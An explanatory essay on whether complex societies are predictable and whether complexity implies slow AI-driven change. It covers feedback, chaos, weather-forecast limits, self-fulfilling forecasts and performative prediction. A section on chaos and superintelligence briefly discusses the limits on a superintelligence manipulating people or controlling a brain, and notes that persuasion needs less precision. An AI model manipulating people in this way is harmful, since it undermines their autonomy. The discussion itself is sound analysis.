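# Are complex societies predictable, and does their complexity mean that transformative technology changes them slowly?

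## What is the argument from complexity to slow change?

The argument from complexity to slow change starts from the observation that a society consists of many people who react to one another and to events. Some writers infer from this that nobody can forecast a society's distant future and that societies absorb disturbances. They conclude that even a technology as important as electricity will change people's lives only gradually. Most current uses of the argument concern artificial intelligence (AI). Writers disagree about whether AI's large effects on work and government will arrive within a few years or over several decades. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is a "normal" technology as the fundamental question in that dispute.

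In full, the argument has four steps:

1. Societies are complex adaptive systems.
2. Nobody can predict such systems far ahead.
3. Such systems adapt to shocks and damp them.
4. So a powerful new technology will change societies slowly.

People often conflate three claims: that the future is hard to predict, that societies dampen shocks, and that change will be slow. Each needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

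### Complex adaptive systems and feedback

A complex adaptive system is a system of many parts that change their behaviour in response to one another and to events. The computer scientist John Holland (2006), in *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems*, listed four features of these systems. The parts, which he called agents, act at the same time and send one another signals. They follow rules of the form "if this signal, then that act". They combine rules into reusable blocks, which lets them cope with new situations. And they change their rules over time, usually in ways that improve their performance.

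Road traffic fits the description. Drivers brake when the car ahead brakes, reuse the same few manoeuvres on unfamiliar roads, and learn to avoid the street that jams at five o'clock, which moves the jam somewhere else. Planets do not fit it, because although even three bodies in space pull on one another in complicated ways, they do not learn from experience. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) contrasts them with the people who make up markets, norms and cultural trends, who do learn.

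Few people in the debate dispute that societies are systems of this kind. But an economy in a long calm and one in a panic both fit the description and differ in their feedback, so the description alone implies little about how quickly a society will change.

Feedback occurs when the result of a change acts back on the change. In negative feedback, the result counteracts the change. For example, when someone opens a window in winter, the room cools, the thermostat switches on the heating, and the temperature rises again. In positive feedback, the result reinforces the change. For example, a rumour about a bank leads a few depositors to withdraw their money. This drains the bank's cash and gives other depositors a stronger reason to withdraw than the rumour did. Their withdrawals may then cause the bank to fail, even if it could have survived the rumour.

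The open window and the rumour are both shocks, that is, disturbances that come from outside the system under study. Damping is the shrinking of a disturbance over time because reactions work against it; amplification is its growth because reactions reinforce it. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the direction of the reaction. Suppose a shock pushes some quantity 8 units away from its usual level, and each round of reactions adds *k* times the current deviation. After *n* rounds the deviation is

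8 × (1 + *k*)ⁿ.

With *k* = −0.5 the deviation runs 8, 4, 2, 1 and fades. With *k* = +0.5 it runs 8, 12, 18, 27. The shock is the same size in both cases, and the system can have just as many parts and connections. Reactions that oppose the shock can also make things worse if they are too strong: with *k* = −2.5 the sequence is 8, −12, 18, −27, and each correction overshoots by more than the last. (Real systems are rarely this tidy, since *k* itself changes as people learn.)

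Calling societies complex adaptive systems does not imply that they damp shocks. *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (2020) lists both reinforcing and restraining loops among the features of such systems. Holland wrote that agents rarely reach equilibrium and that steady states are short-lived at best. He added that every complex adaptive system that researchers had studied carefully has "lever points", places where a simple intervention has a lasting, directed effect. His example was a vaccine, since a small dose permanently changes an immune system. He also thought that there is no theory of where to look for lever points, which makes it hard to rule out that a given technology will act on one.

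The word "shock" can refer to a brief disturbance or a lasting one, and the thermostat analogy suits the brief kind. A technology that people keep using is more like a window left open all winter, so that the heating runs harder and the house settles into a different balance. Adaptation can itself be the change. Families adapted to owning cars by moving to suburbs, and those suburbs are a large part of how the car changed cities. Whether a technology counts as coming from outside also depends on which system one chooses to consider. An AI system comes from outside for a hospital that buys it, but not for the society whose firms and universities built it.

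### What "predictable" has to specify

The claim that society is unpredictable has no definite meaning until someone specifies what quantity is being forecast, how far ahead, how accurately, and what baseline the forecast has to beat. A baseline forecast needs no insight, such as "no change" or the historical average. The prediction horizon for a quantity is how far ahead a forecast of it stays more accurate than the baseline.

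The same information can let a forecaster predict a party's vote share to within a few points but barely predict who will win. If a careful forecaster expects the governing party to get 51 percent of the vote in next year's two-party election, with a standard error of 3 points, that is a rather good estimate of the vote. But a miss of just over one point could reverse the result. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the governing party has only about a 63 percent chance of winning, while a coin toss would pick the winner half the time.

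Turnout at the same election is easier to predict if an error of several points is acceptable. Voting is partly a habit, so the previous election's turnout is often a decent guess. A forecaster might come within two points and still have shown no skill, if copying the previous figure would have done equally well. Two people could therefore agree on the facts while one calls turnout predictable, meaning that errors are small, and the other calls it unpredictable, meaning that nobody improves on the previous figure.

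A longer horizon does not always make a forecast worse. The country's population in twenty years is in some respects easier to forecast than the winner of the election, because everyone who will then be over twenty, apart from future immigrants, is already alive, and death rates by age usually change slowly. Most of the uncertainty comes from births, migration and war. A forecast that serves one purpose can also be useless for another. A pensions ministry could tolerate an error of a few percent, but a planner deciding where to build a primary school could not, since she needs the number of small children in one district.

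The usual definitions of complexity support a narrower claim than the argument needs. According to *Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary*, nobody can predict the behaviour of a complex adaptive system solely from the behaviour of its components. *Modelling cultural evolution* describes social outcomes as ones that no single agent controls or predicts. Both statements are compatible with forecasting the whole from its own past record, as a forecaster does when estimating turnout without a theory of any individual voter. *Predictability, Risk and Online Management in a Complex System of Adaptive Agents* reports a "surprising level of prediction", along with some control, in a model population of adaptive agents after a slight change to the mix of agents. Because a model population is very different from a country, this result shows only that adaptation does not rule out prediction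 in principle.

The claim that societies are unpredictable is also in some tension with the claim that they damp shocks. The temperature of a room with a working thermostat is easy to forecast because the thermostat offsets draughts. Similarly, if a society reliably returned to its old path after disturbances, "much the same as now" would be an excellent forecast of its future. Both claims can be true, but only for different quantities or different horizons. For example, the prices of single shares may jump about while total output stays steady. Anyone who uses both claims in one argument should say which quantity or horizon each applies to.

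### Three senses of "slow"

"Slow" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the technology improves slowly, that people adopt it slowly, or that adopting it has small effects. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They use "invention" to mean developing new AI methods and "innovation" to mean making products with them. Adoption is when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process through which use spreads, and it may require changes to firms, social norms and laws. Delays can arise at any of these stages.

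Their own examples show that change can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay, reports that almost a year after "thinking" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. The technology had improved quickly, but most users had not taken up the improvement. The Knight Institute essay reports that in August 2024 about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, but this use covered only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Many people had adopted the technology but used it for little of their work. These figures date from 2024 and 2025, so they illustrate the distinction but may not describe current use.

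Small effects can also add up. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) guessed that AI would raise economic growth by half a percentage point a year. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, the economy after forty years would be about 22 percent larger than without AI, though few people would notice the difference from one year to the next. Whether this is slow depends on the period considered, and a change that takes forty years can still be transformative, meaning that it alters how people live and produce as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

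### Who holds which part

Few of the writers cited in this debate assert all four steps. The full argument is closer to a composite of claims from people who were often addressing other questions.

The argument derives partly from the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) argued that market outcomes depend on more particular facts than any observer can collect, so economists can forecast general patterns but seldom particular events. Popper held that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Hayek concluded that planning has limits and that governments should tend a society as a gardener tends plants. Unpredictable change can still be fast, and Hayek did not infer in the lecture that societies change slowly.

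Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University, comes closest to making the whole argument, but only if one reads two of his essays together. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that no one can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology, and he expected AI to bring great upheavals. He made his case for a slow take-off two years later and on other grounds, chiefly inefficient sectors and human bottlenecks (a bottleneck is a step that limits total output however much the other steps improve). In that later essay he also comes close to a damping claim, observing that economic growth in North America has stayed remarkably near 2 percent a year through depression and war. He calls the reasons somewhat mysterious and says he cannot model them satisfactorily, so he offers no mechanism for the pattern.

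Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, however fast AI methods improve. In their guide, they also say that the social effects of powerful technologies are unpredictable because they emerge from complex interactions between technology and people, and that technical progress is easier to forecast. They do not claim that societies damp shocks in general. They ask governments to make institutions more resilient, and the Knight Institute essay cites the circuit breakers (automatic halts in trading) that followed the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010. They would have less reason to ask for such measures if they trusted societies to absorb shocks unaided.

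Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, rejects the inference in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen's 2023 essay. The fallacy is to move from "nobody knows what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander was writing about danger, but he also pointed out that when people have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon, and that point applies to the speed of change as well.

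Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they surpass human abilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the same team, directly disputes the claim that change will be slow. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, so the caution of hospitals and courts is a poor guide, and it predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. It agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that progress will be continuous, but argues that an exponential curve is also continuous and can still rise very fast.

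Unpredictability has also led people to expect more upheaval. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes a 2010 essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who described the Industrial Revolution as a period of "basically unpredictable" technological growth and massive, disorienting transformation in human life. Farrell thinks that transformation is still going on two centuries later. He thinks new technologies take a long time to put to use because they require deep social and economic changes, and people fight over which changes to allow and who should benefit.

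## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted, even in principle?

Chaos is the best-developed reason to think that some forecasts will fail however clever the forecaster is. In mathematics, a system is chaotic if it follows fixed rules and tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Someone who knew the starting state exactly could compute its entire future, but measurements always leave some error, and that error grows in the same way.

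### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster's measurement of the starting state is off by a small amount δ₀. In a chaotic system the error after a time *t* is roughly

δ₀ × e^(λ*t*),

where λ (lambda), called the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the horizon *T*:

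*T* ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ / δ₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If Δ is the typical error of a baseline forecast, then beyond *T* the baseline does just as well.

If errors double every day (λ is about 0.69 per day) and the forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times the initial one, the forecast lasts about ten days. Making the instruments ten times as accurate adds 3.3 days. A second tenfold improvement adds another 3.3 days and is usually much harder to achieve. This is why Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues point out in *Predictability*, a review of the mathematics, that the horizon depends mainly on λ and only very weakly on the initial and tolerated errors.

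Some chaotic systems can be predicted far ahead. The solar system is chaotic, yet astronomers can compute the planets' orbits for a few tens of millions of years. At the other extreme, uncertainty about the brain's electrical activity during an epileptic seizure doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, according to *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

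The formula is an approximation. Since λ is a long-run average, errors grow faster than average from some starting states and more slowly from others, so some forecasts last longer than the formula implies. The formula also assumes that the errors are tiny and that the forecaster has the rules exactly right. A faulty model introduces new errors at every step, which better measurements don't remove.

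### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) works through a case simple enough to do by hand. A ball bounces between three discs arranged in a triangle near the top of a flat, frictionless pinball table. Each disc has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the discs are at least *L* = 5 centimetres apart.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They strike the curved disc at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles it, so the balls leave on paths that diverge by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have crossed the 5 centimetres to the next disc, the gap between them is at least

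(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, so twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to at least 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit a disc in the middle while the other missed it.

Here λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and the formula shows how little better measurement helps:

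| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetre | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometre | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometre (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousandfold improvement on the row above and adds about four bounces to the forecast. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes a fourth row useless. Measuring the ball's position to within less than the width of an atom makes its velocity less certain, which spoils the forecast after a similar number of bounces. Heninger concludes that not even "an arbitrary intelligence" with perfect simulations and machinery could predict the ball's path for more than twelve bounces.

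The calculation is sound for the game it describes. Real tables have slopes and bumpers, which make the ball harder to predict, but they also have players, who matter a great deal.

### The two-week limit for weather

Weather is the chaotic system that people have tried hardest to forecast. The usual estimate is that it can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. This estimate goes back to 1966, when the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled in about five days.

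In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect a firmer limit on prediction than the one in pinball. In pinball, every thousandfold improvement in precision lets us predict another four bounces, until we reach the scale of atoms. In Lorenz's model of turbulence, each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last, because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. If the first improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, all the improvements together would never add more than eight days. This limit is the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out too much to establish how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted.

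In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated the limit using the main forecasting model of the European weather centre, ECMWF. For each of six starting dates, they ran the model ten times from starting states that differed by only a tenth of today's measurement error. After 15 days, the forecasts they examined from one December start differed nearly as much as weather picked at random for that time of year. One run predicted slightly mild weather for northern Europe when a severe cold spell in fact arrived.

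Forecasters usually call a weather forecast useful while its pattern of departures from normal correlates at 0.6 or higher with the observed pattern. By that standard, the best forecasts reached about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Zhang and his colleagues estimated that cutting the initial error tenfold would add at most five days. Penn State, where Zhang worked, announced the limit as "about two weeks". Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the experiments, and *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020) restates the five-day figure. These experiments compare a model with itself, so the estimate is only as accurate as the model's representation of how errors grow.

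Machine-learning weather models have since reopened the question. These neural networks learn how the atmosphere changes from one day to the next from about forty years of reconstructed global weather. On common measures, they now beat the best physics-based models over the first week or two of a forecast.

In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learning weather model, to reproduce weather from 2020. For each of 732 starting times, they adjusted the starting state until GraphCast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This reduced errors at ten days by 86 percent on average. When they fitted 61 cases to 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. They infer that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are at least this predictable, and that errors in small eddies may affect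 large patterns less than Lorenz thought.

This result is striking but weaker than it sounds. Vonich and Hakim used the outcome to find the starting states, and they have no method for finding them in advance. When they gave the same starting states to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, so a good part of the adjustment was probably correcting GraphCast's own faults. Chaos may also make this kind of fitting easier. GraphCast is itself chaotic, with errors doubling in about a day, so a search can change the later forecast a lot by changing the starting state slightly. But the adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and on average they strengthened the circulation in the tropics, which is physically sensible.

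A further difficulty is that the new models seem to lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that very small errors in them grow far more slowly than in physics-based models. They blame the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. To test this, they compared four versions of Pangu-Weather that step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the steps got shorter, error growth came to look more like the butterfly effect, and useful skill fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. (A model with one-hour steps also has to run 24 times to cover a day, so ordinary model errors compound more often, which may explain some of the loss.)

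They found the same trade-off in a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast those variables about seven times better than networks given everything. They attribute this to a network's ability to learn the average effect of small motions without picking up the rapid errors that come with them. If so, a forecaster who wants only the broad pattern may be able to predict further ahead by leaving detail out.

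Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales as they should, but the models did not reproduce the fast initial growth of small errors well. The evidence comes from a single starting date and is clearest for NeuralGCM, whose small-scale differences began more than ten times too weak and did not catch up. Still, a model that lacks the mechanism behind the two-week limit is poorly suited to testing it. The theory behind the limit looks less secure than it did ten years ago, although none of these experiments produced a detailed forecast beyond two weeks that anyone could have issued at the time.

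### Why climate is easier than weather

We can predict that Paris will be warmer in July than in January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next July. The seasonal prediction is possible despite chaos because errors eventually stop growing. Two simulated atmospheres that start almost identical diverge until they differ as much as two random days in the same season, and then diverge no further. Both stay within the range set by sunlight, oceans and the composition of the air. Their averages depend on those conditions and hardly at all on the starting state.

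In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for two simulated years. Several broke down, one within about a week, but the most stable, Aurora, followed the cycle of the seasons while producing its own day-to-day weather. It settled into realistic weather even when the researchers started it from a picture of a cat. When they gave it the actual weather of 1 January but labelled the date 1 June, its weather shifted to what is normal for June within days. A smaller version trained without any date information remained stable but had no seasons. In these models, the date drives the seasons, as the changing angle of the sun does in the real atmosphere, and the starting weather soon stops mattering.

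Averages are not always predictable, however. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) lists two exceptions. In some chaotic systems the averages drift unpredictably, and others can settle into any of several different patterns depending on how they start. Forecasting a climate also requires knowing the outside conditions. Climate scientists can estimate how warm the world will be for a given path of emissions, but that path depends on what people do.

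A society's averages, such as its birth rate or crime rate, may hold steady even when individual lives are unpredictable. But a major new technology changes the conditions that kept those averages steady, which makes them harder to forecast.

### Are societies chaotic in this sense?

The cleanest test for chaos would be to run the same society twice with one small difference and check whether the two histories diverge exponentially. Nobody can do this, so researchers look for signs of chaos in records of a single history. They find moments when the system was in nearly the same state and measure how fast the paths that followed diverged. In a chaotic system, these paths stay close for a short while, and then the gap between them grows exponentially. If the fluctuations are mostly noise, the paths tend to jump apart immediately.

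This requires a great deal of data, because the more variables a system has, the longer it takes to return near an earlier state. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that matching weather maps of the whole atmosphere would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Such estimates can mislead, since neural networks later learned to forecast weather from forty years of records, but forecasting did not require them to prove that anything was chaotic. Seventy-five years of quarterly economic statistics provide 300 observations. The method also assumes that the system's rules stay fixed throughout, whereas people change theirs as they learn.

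The evidence is correspondingly thin. AI Impacts, in its survey, treats road traffic as one of the clearest social cases, because engineers can model it as a fluid and its flow can vary chaotically. AI Impacts also mentions some signs of chaos in financial markets but is sceptical of them, because markets have so many variables that chaos is hard to tell from noise, and because traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it vanished. It admits to having little expertise on society as a whole, so it rephrases the question as whether a single person can have a lasting impact on history and leaves it to historians.

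Nobody has shown that whole societies are chaotic in the technical sense, and it seems likely that some parts are and others aren't. λ therefore has no known value for a society, and the formula can't give a horizon without it, so a claim such as "chaos makes society unpredictable beyond ten years" isn't based on a calculation. Societies could still be unpredictable, since a system can be unpredictable without being chaotic.

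### Does chaos put a ceiling on superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would limit even a superintelligence, which they define as a mind with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Even the best possible mind would do some tasks badly, they argue, and predicting a chaotic system far ahead is one of them. This contradicts the common assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything. They also suspect that human behaviour is partly chaotic, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate a person precisely over a long period.

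In the pinball essay, Heninger also argues that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that reliably works, so the limit on prediction becomes a limit on skill. Critics have mostly attacked this step, and their best evidence comes from Heninger's own essay. Professional pinball players score far more than beginners. They keep the ball away from the discs by repeatedly catching it on a flipper and aiming it at a ramp that returns it to the flipper. Heninger takes this as a sign that skilled players have to work around chaos. The critics answer that working around it is a skill, and that the twelve-bounce limit on prediction doesn't show how high a player can score.

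An agent can also correct its course as it goes. Suppose a player could return the ball to within a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce. The error would typically grow to about 5 millimetres before the next correction, but it would never build up, however long the game lasted. The player would need to predict only one bounce ahead. Engineers use this kind of fast feedback on the turbulent plasma in fusion reactors, which they cannot forecast in detail.

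In a contest, an agent only has to predict better than its rivals. By the table above, a player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces ahead, while one who measures a thousand times more precisely can predict about seven. Neither can predict the fifteenth bounce, but the second player can win at the fifth, which the first cannot predict.

These replies have limits too, because some tasks offer no predictable route. For example, a mind that has to name the winning lottery numbers a year in advance cannot avoid the chaotic part of the machine unless it can tamper with the draw. Correcting errors along the way is also hard. AI Impacts notes that a controller has to act on the same kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, and faster than the errors grow. It argues that complete control of a human brain could require intervening more than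 once a second, with microscopic precision. Persuading people, as advertisers do, takes much less. Rivals can also interfere, and spoiling a plan may take less intelligence than making it.

I think chaos limits how far ahead any mind can predict certain details, but how much that mind can achieve depends on whether it needs to predict them.

### What chaos implies about speed

Chaos amplifies small differences instead of damping them. If each round of reactions to a shock adds *k* times the current deviation, the pinball has a *k* of at least 4. A disturbance that would die out in a damped system permanently changes the path of a chaotic one. Believing that a society is chaotic is therefore no reason to expect it to absorb a shock, and is some reason to expect even minor events to alter its course.

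A chaotic society would not necessarily change quickly. λ measures how fast two possible futures diverge from each other, not how fast either one departs from the present. The atmosphere is always chaotic, yet one July is much like the last. Conversely, an industry that grows by a steady 30 percent a year is not chaotic and is easy to forecast while the trend lasts, yet after a decade it is almost fourteen times its original size.

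A technology in continued use can also shift the averages themselves. How fast they shift depends on how strong its influence is and how people and institutions respond to it, neither of which can be inferred from λ.

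## Why do people's reactions make societies hard to predict?

People may change their plans when they hear a forecast, whereas forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it rains. They also make discoveries that no earlier forecaster could have allowed for, and they copy one another, so a few early choices can sway thousands of later ones.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Reflexivity occurs when a forecast or expectation affects the thing it is about. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton named its best-known form, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which people act on a false belief and their actions make it true. Merton illustrated this with a run on a bank, but the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) notes that he applied it mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists of his time thought of Black workers as strikebreakers and so kept them out of their unions.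 Without access to union jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to take work during strikes, which seemed to confirm the belief. A self-fulfilling prophecy can run its course in a day, as in a bank run, or keep an arrangement in place for decades, as this kind of prejudice can.

A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing what people do. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it and fill it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting unworkable, because any forecast with enough authority would set off economic activity that changed the outcome.

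Two papers published in 1954 examined whether a public forecast could still come true when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with prices, and Herbert Simon's paper dealt with elections.

Suppose a candidate in a two-way race would get 40 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Publishing a forecast of *p* attracts voters who like to back a popular candidate, so the result becomes

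0.40 + 0.3*p*.

A forecaster who predicts that a candidate will get 40 percent of the vote will be right if she keeps the forecast secret. If she publishes it, and publication adds 0.3 times the forecast to the candidate's share, the candidate gets 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 52 percent. She can allow for this reaction by looking for a forecast that equals its own result. Solving *p* = 0.40 + 0.3*p* gives *p* = 0.40/0.7, or about 57.1 percent. If she publishes that figure, her forecast will be accurate, but publishing it will have made a losing candidate win.

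A square graph can show Simon's argument that such a forecast exists. The forecast runs along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent, so the forecast equals the result on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. A second line shows the result of each forecast after people react to it. Because results can't be below 0 or above 100 percent, this line must start on or above the diagonal at the left edge and end on or below it at the right edge. If the line has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

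If people's reactions change abruptly at some point, a correct public forecast may not exist. Suppose that some of a candidate's supporters grow complacent and stay home when a forecast gives him 50 percent of the vote or more, so he gets 48 percent. If the forecast is below 50, they vote and he gets 52. No public forecast is then correct. A forecast of exactly 50 percent misses by only two points, which may be good enough for some purposes, but any forecast above or below 50 is wrong about who will win.

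In a large electorate, such breaks are probably uncommon, because different people change their minds at different points, which smooths the line. They seem more likely when many people watch the same threshold. For example, if parties need 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, a small party's supporters may desert it together when a poll shows it at 4.9 percent.

A more common difficulty is that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If voters in the first example react only half as strongly as the forecaster expects, then after her forecast of 57.1 percent the candidate gets 48.6 percent and loses. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, later stated the result cautiously, claiming that in most self-defeating cases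 at least one correct forecast exists "conceptually". Even that claim may be too strong for some markets. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of trade under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Learning from the reaction

A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react could publish a forecast, see the result, and publish that result as her next forecast. If voters react the same way every time, the results in the first election example are 52, 55.6, 56.7 and 57.0 percent. Each round reduces the error to three tenths of its previous size, so she soon gets close to the right answer.

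Repeatedly correcting a forecast to match the result fails if people react too strongly to it. Suppose that, in the middle of the range, publishing a forecast of *p* leads to a result of −0.20 + 1.4*p*. A forecast of 50 percent would come true. But a forecast of 51 percent leads to 51.4, publishing that leads to 52.0, and publishing that leads to 52.7. Each correction moves the forecast further from the correct one of 50 percent.

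Machine learning has the same problem, because companies retrain their models on data that the models have influenced. A bank's model might judge a borrower risky, which leads the bank to charge more interest, which makes the borrower likelier to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied such cases in the paper that founded the field, also called *Performative Prediction*. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

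ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. γ measures how sharply the model's error curve bends upwards around its best fit, and β measures how much a change in the data or the model can change the slope of that curve. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If the forecaster in the election examples uses squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1, which the reaction of 0.3 meets and the reaction of 1.4 does not.

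Outside these conditions, retraining can fail even in simple cases. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the requirement on the shape of the error curve by slightly changing the assumption about how the data respond. But all these results assume that people always react to the same model in the same way, and after several rounds they may learn to react differently.

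A stable model can also be a poor one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data such a model produces never contradict it. They distinguish learning, in which a forecaster fits the world as it is, from steering, in which the forecaster makes the world easier to forecast. For example, when a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. The site's predictions are then correct partly because it influences what people see.

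Even when people's reaction jumps suddenly, a forecaster can be right on average by randomising her forecasts. In the example of the complacent supporters, suppose she tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 49.9 or 50 percent. Her average forecast is 49.95 and the average result is 50, so she is nearly right on average, but she misses by about two points each time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster can always efficiently find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people react. He also showed that such forecasts can fail to explain any of the differences between outcomes. Similarly, someone who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is right on average but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

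Whether reactions make a forecast easier or harder depends largely on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera models a group of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. When a group contains enough hermits, their choices tend to offset one another and the group settles into one stable state. A forecaster who could predict that state privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people believe her. When nearly everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends on what they expect, so a forecaster can make her own forecast come true if they fully believe her, but she can't count on this if they only half believe her.

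### Discoveries nobody has made yet

In a preface to the 1957 book edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper gave a different argument that nobody can predict the course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. He was attacking the belief, which he attributed to Marx among others, that social scientists can discover laws that govern history.

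The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Popper supported by arguing that no predictor, whether a person or a machine, can work out its own future results in advance. If a physicist could state today, with all the supporting reasoning, the theory she will discover next year, she would already have discovered it. He thought the same applied to a whole society of scientists who share their results.

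This argument is convincing about the content of discoveries, but people can still forecast a good deal. Popper himself limited the conclusion to developments that new knowledge might affect, and he accepted that economists could predict what would happen under stated conditions. Forecasters can also predict that someone will solve a problem even if they can't predict how. For several decades, the price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total amount ever produced has doubled. An analyst could have extended that trend fairly successfully without foreseeing any of the inventions behind it. And once a discovery exists, forecasting its spread doesn't require predicting its content, although later discoveries may speed up that spread or replace the original discovery.

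Breakthroughs are hard to predict from trends of this kind. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States had built and used atomic bombs. Rutherford knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive, so ignorance of the field is unlikely to explain his mistake. Anyone who forecasts that a technology will change society slowly over fifty years is also forecasting that nobody will discover a way to speed up the change, and Popper's argument does not support that.

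### Hit songs and viral tweets

Nobody can run a country's history twice, but the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar with a small music market. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes the experiment, known as Music Lab. About 14,000 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, visited a page that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to songs, rate them and download them for free.

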